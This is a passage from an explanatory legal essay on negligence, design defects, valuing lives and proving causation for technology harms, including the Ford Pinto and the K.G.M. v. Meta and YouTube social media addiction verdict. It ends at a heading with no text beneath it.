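How much the maker should spend also depends on what other people do. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give an example with a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 loss, an expected loss of $100. The injurer could remove the risk for $60, or the victim could halve it for $40. If neither acts, both are careless. But if the victim has already spent $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so the injurer need not spend $60 to remove it. The total cost is then $90, although the injurer could have removed the whole risk for $60.

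A maker could benefit in the same way from precautions that parents and schools take only because its product is dangerous. A court can avoid this result by asking what the maker should have done if everyone else had taken only the precautions that make sense when the maker is careful. In the example, the victim would then spend nothing and the injurer would have to spend the $60.

With safeguard A in place, nine people a year still suffer serious injuries. They have no claim in negligence because the maker has taken reasonable care. Whether the maker should pay them anyway is a question about strict liability.

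### Two tests for a defective design

In August 1970, Ray Barker was using a high-lift loader to raise timber on a steep building site in California. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and falling timber struck him as he ran. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers, arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine. The makers blamed Barker's inexperience and the slope.

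In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), a jury found for the makers of a loader. The California Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court's opinion sets out two tests, and a design that fails either is defective.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A car whose brakes stop working in the rain would fail this test, and the driver might not have to identify the faulty part. The test is less useful when consumers don't know how safe the product could be. Few parents know what a recommender system can detect about their daughter, so they are unlikely to have expectations about what it should do.

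Under the risk-utility test, which Tobriner calls "risk-benefit", the jury weighs the danger of the design against its benefits. It may consider how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and its users.

This test resembles the Hand formula but differs in two ways that favour the injured person. Once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because it has most of the technical information. The jury may also judge the design with hindsight. A maker can therefore lose even if it did everything a careful company would have done.

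Many other states require more from the injured person. In 1997 the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law, adopted a stricter rule for design defects. The injured person must generally identify a "reasonable alternative design" (a practical, safer design the maker could have used at acceptable cost) and show that without it the product was not reasonably safe. She does not have to build a prototype, but she will probably need an expert to explain how the design would work. In California, a safer alternative is only one of the factors considered.

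### When a missing safe state is a defect

Barker's experts also complained that the lever for levelling the load had no automatic lock and that the transmission had no "park" position. Either feature would have given the loader a safer resting state. The makers replied that the manual lock was good enough and that no transmission made for such vehicles had a park position. They also said that seat belts, which Barker also wanted, would have made it harder to escape in an emergency.

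Because of this last argument, proving that a safe state was missing is not enough. The injured person has to name the state and the hazard it would control, and a court has to consider what new dangers it would create. A microwave oven that keeps running with its door open is plainly defective, since a switch to stop it costs little and nobody needs to cook with the door open. But a hospital ventilator should not shut down at every minor fault.

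An existing product can show that a safer design was practical. The Therac-25's predecessor had independent interlocks. The Boeing 737 MAX already carried a second sensor, so comparing the two readings would mainly have added software, testing and training costs.

A product can also worsen a harm that began elsewhere. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after his car hit a metal fence and the door came open. His family argued that a better latch would have kept him in the car, where he might have been hurt but would have lived. The California Supreme Court described this as a claim about the "enhancement" of an injury, since the latch had played no part in the original impact. In a similar claim of amplified harm, the girl's parents need not argue that the video app caused her first interest in dieting, only that a reasonable design would have kept her from getting so ill.

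The parents' alternative design would be the same app with a limit on long runs of dieting clips. The app already identifies users who like dieting clips in order to show them more, so it can find long runs without diagnosing anybody. That would answer the company if it argued that it cannot tell who is ill, as it might. The parents would still have to show that the limit would have helped her, and Section 230 might block the claim before a court considered the design.

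### Industry custom and standards

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter after at least some of their masters received a weather report. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because their own radios were not working. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of the two tugs could say it had followed ordinary practice.

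In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) rejected that excuse. An adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He accepted that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade already do, so custom is useful evidence. It can also count against a maker. If one video service successfully limits dieting clips, its rivals will find it harder to argue that it can't be done.

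Courts generally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof. A federal statute dealt with radio transmitters, which ships use to call for help, but Hand held that the statute had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver. Breaking a safety rule carries more weight, and in many states it can establish carelessness by itself.

The United States has no single federal standard of care for AI. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects courts to assemble one from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, companies' own policies and expert testimony. A company can argue that it followed the practice of the time and that the injured person is relying on hindsight.

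Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already carry legal force through negligence law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tugboat case, which they cite, only partly supports their argument, because it shows that a court can demand more than an industry usually does, but not that a court will adopt any particular standard. A framework for managing risk is also mostly about process, so the video app's maker could hold every recommended meeting, document every risk and still set its recommender to maximise viewing time.

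In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest treating an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This is closer to how courts examine a loader or a car, and it would stop a maker from relying on good paperwork to defend a badly designed system.

Legislatures can give standards more weight. A Texas act protects AI developers who comply with the NIST framework or another nationally recognised one, as Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so its protection does not determine how a jury should weigh evidence of compliance in a private negligence case.

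### Internal warnings and later fixes

A warning from an employee can prove that the maker foresaw the danger, or should have. Och warns that an injured person's lawyers may also present a company's public commitment to best practice as a duty the company failed to meet. She advises companies to keep their AI policies realistic and to follow them.

Some companies respond by writing less down. In 2014 the US government fined General Motors (GM) $35 million for failing to report faulty ignition switches, which had caused 13 documented deaths. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes how GM told its staff to avoid the word "defect". Employees called it the "GM nod" when people in a meeting agreed to a safety measure that everyone knew would not happen. Such habits leave fewer documents for a jury to read, but also make it harder for managers to find and fix a problem.

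In US federal courts, an injured person generally cannot use a fix made after an accident to prove carelessness or a defect, because makers might otherwise leave a danger in place to avoid seeming to admit fault. The person can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the fix was feasible if the maker denies it. California courts also allow such evidence in strict liability claims.

These rules matter more for software because makers change it so often. If the video app introduced a limit on dieting clips after the girl became ill, her lawyers might be unable to use the change to prove that the old version was carelessly designed. A user who became ill a year later could use it, because the company would have taken that precaution before her illness. If the company later removed the limit, she could also ask why.

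### The Ford Pinto

On 28 May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Ford Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her. The car stalled, another hit it from behind at roughly 28 to 37 miles an hour, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns, and Grimshaw needed years of surgery.

Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, recounts the evidence in the light most favourable to the victims, as appeal courts do after a verdict in their favour. Ford wanted a car that weighed at most 2,000 pounds and cost at most $2,000. Because of the car's styling, the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with exposed bolts in front of it and only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests, tanks leaked after impacts at 21 miles an hour, while modified cars passed. A set of changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in a crash at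 34 to 38 miles an hour.

Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced sum.

The case became famous largely because of a different document. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of delaying cheap improvements for eight years because an internal analysis found them unprofitable. The magazine printed the figures in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

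| What the change would prevent | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from burns | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |

The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million. On these numbers, it was not worth making.

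The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that readers were wrong to take this as Ford's reason for leaving the Pinto unsafe. The memo concerned American cars in general, not the Pinto, according to a summary of his article in *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* on Overlawyered, a blog critical of tort lawsuits. As its heading shows, the memo dealt with fuel leaking when a car rolls over, whereas the Pinto's notorious fires followed collisions from behind. Ford's analysts prepared it in 1973, after Gray's death, in response to a proposed federal rule, and were not estimating what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The $200,000 value came from the federal safety regulator and included only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering, as a teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, shows.

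Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford, because the crash tests and the price of the fixes are separate evidence. So is an April 1971 report on how much Ford would save by postponing changes to its fuel systems. Ford's executives discussed that report more than a year before the accident. When Ford built Gray's car, the federal rear-impact standard that the Pinto failed in tests was only a proposal, but Ford was still liable for punitive damages.

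### Pricing lives

Regulators now use the value of a statistical life instead of figures like $200,000. This value is based on how much money people accept in exchange for a small risk. If each of 10,000 workers earns an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure when Viscusi wrote, and has since raised it to more than $13 million.

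The value of a statistical life is about ten times a worker's lost earnings, which make up much of what a court typically awards for a death. Viscusi explains that damages work like insurance for the family after a death, while the value of a statistical life measures what it is worth to prevent one. A company that uses expected court awards as L in the Hand formula will therefore spend too little on safety.

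The value placed on a life could decide whether the Pinto's design was careless. AGSM puts the deaths in such accidents at fewer than 30, among about two million cars. Suppose the $15.30 changes would have prevented 25 of them. Fitting the changes to every car would have cost about $31 million. At $200,000 a life, the benefit is $5 million and the changes fail the test. The $9.1 million figure is roughly $1.7 million in early-1970s prices. At that value, the benefit is more than $42 million and the changes pass, even without counting burn injuries.

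The usual reply to the many people who object to putting any price on a life is that every design implies one, because a maker could always spend more on safety. Viscusi points out that cars built like tanks would kill fewer people but cost more and burn more fuel. He also borrows an example from Justice Stephen Breyer, who considered a rule costing $100 billion to save ten lives a year for forty years. Breyer calculated that this is like asking each buyer to pay an extra $48,077 for a car that reduces the risk of death by 5 percent.

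This reply shows that makers cannot avoid trade-offs, but it does not show that wages give the right price. Workers may not know the risks or may have no better job available, and poorer workers tend to accept less money for the same risk. Regulators deal with part of this problem by using a single figure for rich and poor, but the victim still has not agreed to the bargain. Viscusi's standard is the level of safety that fully informed consumers would choose, but Richard Grimshaw, a child in somebody else's car, was not the consumer.

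Jurors may also be angry that a company calculated the expected deaths and went ahead with the design. Viscusi argues that juries punished car makers for doing such analyses at all, and he cites experiments with mock jurors which suggest that even a sound analysis would not protect a company. He infers that this punishment probably encouraged GM's later silence about safety. He wants companies to have legal protection for their risk analyses.

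Broad protection could hide documents like Ford's 1971 report. A narrower rule could bar punitive damages imposed merely because a company weighed costs against lives, while still letting a jury see what the company knew and decided. Viscusi also wants regulators to base penalties on the value of a statistical life. With 13 documented deaths, GM's penalty would have been about $118 million instead of $35 million.

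### A small risk to many people

The Hand formula is easiest to apply to a machine that occasionally injures someone. Amplified harm may involve a tiny added risk to each of a vast number of users. Suppose the video app has 100 million users, 1 percent of whom would develop an eating disorder anyway, and the app raises each user's risk by 1 in 100,000. The increase is negligible for any one user, but across all users it means 1,000 additional illnesses. If each illness is a loss of $300,000, the total loss is $300 million.

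An increase this small is so hard to measure that the maker could be causing $300 million of harm a year without anyone being able to prove it statistically. To detect it by comparing users with non-users, researchers would need about 1.5 billion people in each group, allowing a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. A study of users already at risk could be much smaller if the app affects them more. Otherwise a court would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as internal research or cases in which doctors can trace how a patient's illness developed.

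Now suppose that a limit on dieting clips would prevent half the additional illnesses, a benefit worth $150 million, and would cost $20 million to build and run. The burden also includes the loss to other users, some of whom want those clips for good reasons. If the average user loses convenience worth $1 a year, the total burden is $120 million and the maker should introduce the limit. If the loss is $2, the burden is $220 million and the maker need not. Nobody can measure convenience precisely enough to tell whether the loss is $1 or $2.

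The company may also want to count lost advertising revenue. A court should be sceptical, because some of that revenue comes from girls who watch more as they become more ill. Viewing time is a poor measure of benefit if the product works by making it hard to stop watching.

Even if the sums were right, they would mean that 100 million trivial inconveniences outweigh 500 serious illnesses. Society accepts similar trade-offs, such as setting speed limits above walking pace. But drivers share both the risk and the convenience, whereas the app's risk falls mainly on a vulnerable minority. A jury deciding what a reasonable company would do might give this uneven risk more weight than the formula does.

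Some losses have no agreed price, such as months of distress over a false debt or a teenager's humiliation when classmates share a fake photograph. Courts often refuse to compensate such losses, so a maker that considers only its likely legal bills may value them at nothing, which would repeat the mistake of pricing a life by court awards. A maker can still compare designs without pricing every loss. If a change costs little and most users would not notice it, even a low value for distress would justify it.

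### Overseers who cannot keep up

Makers and operators often rely on a person to check an AI system's decisions, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that people are sometimes unable to do such checks. A hospital might buy a tool because it detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. If a doctor has to verify its findings by eye, the burden in the Hand formula "approaches infinity". Either the formula then gives no useful answer, or the doctor and the hospital escape liability because the precaution was impossible.

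People also stop paying attention to a system that is usually right. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed for several minutes to notice a fault in the automatic throttle. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a poorly designed system. The driver may still have been careless, but the company that relied on her attention may also be to blame.

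A check that doctors cannot perform is a less serious problem for the formula than Htin suggests. It shows only that the doctor need not verify every finding by eye. The hospital could take other precautions, such as testing the tool on scans with known diagnoses or ordering a biopsy before major surgery, and a court can weigh the cost of each against the injuries it would prevent. The court should also judge the system as if any check that people cannot perform were missing.

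Htin's own proposals are mostly precautions of this kind. A judge using software that predicts reoffending could write down her reasoning before seeing its score. A system could warn users when a case differs from its training data, and operators could practise responding to failures. Htin would also presume that a maker was negligent when its system causes harm nobody can explain, unless the maker followed a recognised process for managing risk. The justification is that a maker can usually make a system understandable more cheaply than all its customers can check an opaque one.

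The duty would continue after release. Car makers have to recall vehicles to replace a part, but an AI company can often fix a known fault by sending out an update. This lowers B, so Htin thinks courts should expect quick repairs.

Htin expects carelessness to be "mathematically evident" when an operator skips cheap design steps and serious harm follows. That is too optimistic, because the low cost of a step and the severity of an injury do not show how likely the step was to prevent the injury. Htin's proposed central database of AI failures and near misses would help. If enough operators reported to it, courts and insurers could estimate the probability of harm (P) from recorded failures, and a maker could no longer claim ignorance of a fault its competitors had reported.

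## Proving cause and dividing responsibility

A person who sues over a careless design must prove that it caused harm. If the girl's parents persuade a jury that the video app should have limited dieting clips, they must still prove that the lack of a limit harmed their daughter. This is often the hardest part of a claim for amplified harm, because the same illness occurs without the technology.

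### "But for" cause and substantial factors

Under the "but for" test, the parents must show that their daughter would probably have escaped the harm if the app had had the limit. The test fails when two causes would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two careless campers light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Each camper can truthfully say that the house would have burned without his fire, so under the test neither would be liable.

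Many American courts avoid this result by asking whether each camper's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), treats conduct as a substantial factor if a reasonable person would think it helped to bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the harm can have other causes too.

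The phrase usually helps claimants less than its wording suggests. Under an optional sentence in the instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if "the same harm" would have occurred without it, so except in cases like the two fires, a claimant generally has to pass the "but for" test as well. Much then depends on what counts as the same harm. If the girl would have had a mild eating disorder without the app and has a severe one with it, the maker can argue that she would have been ill anyway, but not that her illness would have been as severe.

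The harm must also be of a kind that the maker could have foreseen. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour. The oil later caught fire during welding work and burned a wharf. The judges held that the ship's operator was not liable in negligence for the fire because, on the evidence, nobody could reasonably have expected the oil to burn on water. A defendant can still be liable without foreseeing how severe the harm would be or exactly how it would happen.

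### Victims who were already vulnerable

In 1950 a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip at an English factory that had not shielded him properly. The tissue in his lip was already prone to cancer. The burn set the cancer off, and he died three years later. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), the court held the employer liable for his death. Under what lawyers call the "eggshell skull" rule, a careless defendant must pay for the full harm to an unusually fragile victim, even if an ordinary person would have had only a minor injury. However, the judge reduced the damages because the man might have developed cancer without the burn.

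If the victim is already ill, the defendant pays only for making the illness worse. Suppose the girl's treatment costs $160,000 but would have cost $40,000 if the app's maker had not been careless. The maker owes the extra $120,000, plus compensation for the added suffering. Often nobody can separate the original illness from the added harm. Some US courts then make the defendant pay for the entire condition, because they think the careless party should bear the uncertainty. Others require the claimant to prove how much harm the defendant added.

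A maker therefore can't escape liability by showing that most users were unharmed, but it can reduce what it owes by showing how ill the claimant would have become anyway. This is why defendants in these cases look so closely at a claimant's childhood.

### What population figures can prove

Suppose a million people use an app and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, would develop an illness without it. If using the app multiplies the risk by 1.3, 26,000 will become ill, which is 6,000 more than without it. The chance that the app caused any one person's illness is about 23 percent, as in the earlier group of 1,000 girls, so nobody can prove a case on that evidence alone.

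If the app instead multiplies the risk by 2.5, there will be 50,000 cases, of which 30,000 are extra. The chance that the app caused any one person's illness is then 60 percent. All 50,000 people could recover full damages, although 20,000 of them would have been ill anyway.

In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by R, the chance that it caused a given case is

(R − 1) / R.

Some courts look for evidence that an exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury, because only then does the estimated probability that it caused a particular person's injury exceed one half. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the families' experts could not show a doubling.

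The formula uses an average risk, so evidence about one person can change the result. In the first example, the app adds 0.6 percentage points to a risk of 2 percent. For a girl with no family history and a happy home, the ordinary risk might be only 0.5 percent. If the app still adds 0.6 points, the chance that it caused her illness rises to 0.6 in 1.1, or about 55 percent. For a girl whose ordinary risk is 6 percent, the same increase means the chance is only 9 percent. But the app may do more harm to people who are already vulnerable. If it triples the second girl's risk from 6 to 18 percent, the chance that it caused her illness is 67 percent. A troubled childhood can therefore weaken or strengthen a claim, depending on how the technology interacts with other causes.

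The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that counting extra cases can understate how many people an exposure harmed. Some of the 20,000 people who would have fallen ill anyway might have done so years later without the app. If the app brought the illness forward for 8,000 of them, it harmed 14,000 of the 26,000 people who fell ill, or 54 percent, although there were still only 6,000 extra cases. An app can also protect some users while harming others. If it prevented 4,000 illnesses and caused 10,000, there would again be 6,000 extra cases, but the chance that the app caused any given person's illness would be 38 percent.

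The objection is sound, but claimants will find it hard to use, because no one can tell from a count of cases how many illnesses came early or how many the app prevented. The objection does mean that a court should treat the 23 percent as a minimum, if the underlying study is reliable. A person whose illness came early can claim only for the years of health she lost.

California's courts do not always require evidence of a doubled risk before letting an expert testify. In *Garner v. BNSF* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust for the lymphoma that killed his father, a railway worker. An expert calculated that such exposure causes between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and thought it was more likely than not a cause of the lymphoma. About 2 percent of Americans, or 20,000 per million, develop this type of lymphoma at some point, so even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma,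 the exposure would account for well under half of the cases. The trial judge excluded the expert because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that disease. The appeal court reversed, reasoning that studies show only associations and that a qualified expert may use judgment to infer a cause from them.

### Market shares and partial payment

Judith Sindell's mother took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage, while she was pregnant. Sindell developed a tumour as an adult and blamed the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, many using an identical formula, and she could not find out which one had made the pills her mother took.

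In an earlier case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third and one pellet hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. But with 200 possible makers, the one responsible might not be among the companies Sindell sued. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court held that if she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 20 percent of sales would pay 20 percent. It would pay some people who had not been harmed by its pills, but across many lawsuits its total payments would roughly match the harm it did.

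Market-share liability does little to help the girl with the eating disorder. It helped Sindell because she didn't know which company had made the drug she blamed. The girl knows who made the app, but she doesn't know whether it caused her harm. Social media apps also differ from one another, unlike the identical pills in Sindell's case, so a company's share of users is a poor measure of its share of the harm.

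Proportional recovery fits her problem better. Each person who falls ill receives a fraction of her loss equal to the chance that the defendant caused it. If each illness in the earlier examples is a loss of $100,000, the results are:

| | Risk multiplied by 1.3 | Risk multiplied by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People who fall ill | 26,000 | 50,000 |
| Extra cases | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Loss from extra cases | $600 million | $3 billion |
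| Maker pays under the ordinary rule | Nothing | $5 billion |
| Maker pays under proportional recovery | $600 million | $3 billion |

Under the ordinary rule, the maker of the less dangerous app pays nothing, and the maker of the more dangerous one pays for more harm than it caused. Proportional recovery gives both makers the right incentive, but it pays 20,000 people the app did not harm and gives those it did harm only part of their loss. It also requires a reliable estimate of the risk. Even a 1 percent increase in risk would give every patient a small claim, and the legal costs could easily exceed the payments.

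American courts have mostly confined claims for "loss of chance" to medicine. If a doctor's careless delay reduces a patient's chance of survival from 45 percent to 15 percent and she dies, her family loses under the "but for" test, since she would probably have died anyway. Many states still let the family recover for the lost 30 percentage points, often as 30 percent of the full damages. A hospital can usually estimate those odds from the records of similar patients, but no comparable figures exist for a social media app.

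### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

In February 2026 a case about social media addiction went before a jury for the first time in the United States. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley at the trial. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) gives her age on joining Instagram as 11. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13.

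Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* that Kaley posted more than 200 videos on YouTube and opened nearly two dozen accounts on the two services. She told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child, ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and used filters to improve her face in photographs. She said she kept going back even when people bullied her there. She developed anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on flaws in their appearance.

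She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap for negligence. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her lawyers blamed features that they said kept children watching: endless feeds ("infinite scroll"), videos that start by themselves, constant notifications and beauty filters. Because of Section 230, the jurors had to disregard the content she saw.

Meta tried to end the case before trial by arguing that infinite scroll had merely led Kaley to other people's posts. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that a feature can itself cause harm by drawing a user into compulsive viewing, and that a jury would have to decide whether that had happened here. She also let a failure-to-warn claim go ahead. Neither Kaley nor her mother had seen any safety warning about Instagram. Her mother learned of the dangers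 from the television programme *60 Minutes*, and testified that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Her testimony is direct evidence on the "but for" question, though a parent looking back may sincerely overestimate what a warning would have changed.

### The expert evidence

Experts in such cases address general causation, which is whether a product can cause this kind of harm in people, and specific causation, which is whether it harmed this claimant. The companies tried to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' general causation experts, arguing in part that the experts could not separate the effects of features from the effects of content. Kuhl rejected that argument in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). General causation experts had to say only that the features could cause harm, and did not have to rule out content as another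 cause. She noted that juries already make similar distinctions. For example, if an employer unlawfully fires a woman during her divorce and she becomes depressed, the jury has to decide how much of the depression came from losing the job.

One of these experts, Gary Goldfield, reviewed five years of research and then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, including whether the exposure came before the harm, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether different studies agree. The companies complained that he had lumped together different illnesses and different platforms. Kuhl left that complaint for cross-examination and excluded only Goldfield's opinion on what the companies knew or should have known.

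Some of her reasoning about the science is less convincing. She suggested that when studies find harm without recording what teenagers watched, the harm probably comes from design features that all the platforms share rather than from content. But every teenager in these studies encounters both, so without measuring content the studies cannot show which one caused the harm.

At the trial, the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke identified the recommendation algorithms and eight other features as potentially addictive (Swift, 2026, *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial*). She also said that about 40 percent of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now have a social media addiction (California Insider, *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*). That figure is a poor guide to teenagers in general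 because the clinic treats addiction.

Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specialises in adolescent addiction, testified about Kaley herself. She thought Kaley was addicted, that YouTube had prepared the way for Instagram, and that Kaley's social media use and her other troubles had made each other worse, "like a snowball rolling down a hill". Meta's lawyer pointed out that Bagot was the only doctor who had reviewed Kaley's records and concluded she was addicted, and that Bagot had never diagnosed a social media addiction in her own adolescent patients. The defence also noted that Bagot had spent only a few hours with Kaley.

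Sonia Krishna, a psychiatrist called by the defence, interviewed Kaley for three hours and read more than 200 medical records. *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her view that Kaley's mental health would have been the same without social media. She blamed inherited risk, a volatile family, bullying and learning disorders that doctors had noted before Kaley went online. She saw Kaley's heavy use as a way of coping with these problems. She added that Kaley had improved once her underlying conditions were treated, although nobody had tried to reduce her social media use.

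That last point is some of the better evidence for the defence, because it concerns a change in Kaley's own life. A record of how she fared during long periods away from her phone would have been even better. California Insider's *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that both experts broadly agreed with her earlier diagnoses but disagreed about addiction. The standard American manual of mental disorders does not list social media addiction.

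Meta relied heavily on Kaley's home life. Its lawyer showed the jury videos Kaley had taken of her mother yelling at her, and referred her nearly 20 times to her earlier sworn testimony, which contradicted some of her answers (Fortune (2026)). Meta's spokesperson said that none of her therapists had identified social media as "the cause". But Alison Pratt, who had treated her since 2020, testified that she believed social media had contributed to Kaley's anxiety and depression (Dinzeo (2026), *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint*). Pratt's evidence doesn't contradict Meta's statement, but it still supports Kaley because a contributing cause can be enough.

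YouTube relied more on how little she had used the features at issue. Its data showed that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average since it launched in 2020. YouTube compared the rest of its service to television.

### The verdict

In his closing argument, Kaley's lawyer Mark Lanier showed the jurors a cupcake and explained that it contained very little baking soda but would not have risen without it (Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*). The example fairly illustrates a small but necessary cause, but the parties disputed whether Instagram was one.

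Kuhl had told the jurors that a defendant could not avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, they had to answer seven questions:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was its negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did it know, or should it have known, that Instagram was or was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable way?
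4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jurors answered yes to all seven questions and found YouTube liable too. Nine of the 12 had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It also found that both had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed punitive damages. These were $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Of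 the $6 million total, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

The 70 percent measures Meta's responsibility relative to YouTube's, not Instagram's share of the blame for Kaley's illness. The *Verdict Form* on damages listed only Meta and YouTube, and their percentages had to add up to 100. It had no line for her family, her genes, the people who bullied her or the two companies that had settled. If the jurors thought that part of her suffering had other causes, they had to leave that part out when they set the $3 million, and nobody knows whether they did.

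The answers also don't show which feature the jurors blamed, because each question concerned Instagram's design or operation as a whole. A company trying to avoid a similar verdict could not tell from this one whether to switch off autoplay, limit notifications or remove the beauty filters. *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that before suing, people should have to name the feature at fault, the danger the company could have foreseen from it and the precaution it should have taken, and show that this failure led to the injury. That would suit ordinary negligence law, in which a court compares what the maker did with what it should have done. But several features together may have kept Kaley watching, and requiring her to isolate the effect of each one could defeat a valid claim.

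Much of the most striking evidence concerned knowledge and motive rather than cause. An internal Meta document described bringing children in "as tweens", and others listed users under 13 as a "big bet" and time spent as a goal. Jurors could reasonably use such documents to decide what Meta foresaw and whether it deserved punishment, but a plan to attract children does not show that the product made one of them ill.

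### The attempt to overturn it

Both companies asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). In her ruling, as quoted in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley, she found enough evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor in the harm. A judge deciding whether to throw out a verdict asks only whether the evidence could support it. California judges have more freedom to weigh the evidence themselves when deciding on a new trial, so her refusal to order one supports the jury's verdict slightly more strongly.

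Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman lists possible grounds, including that the plaintiff did not cleanly prove causation, given her earlier trauma. Appeal judges usually defer to a jury on facts, so the companies may do better with legal arguments about Section 230 and free speech. Few later cases have tested the evidence again. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial (Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026)), and Meta settled the next Los Angeles case during jury selection.

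### What research finds about social media and mental health

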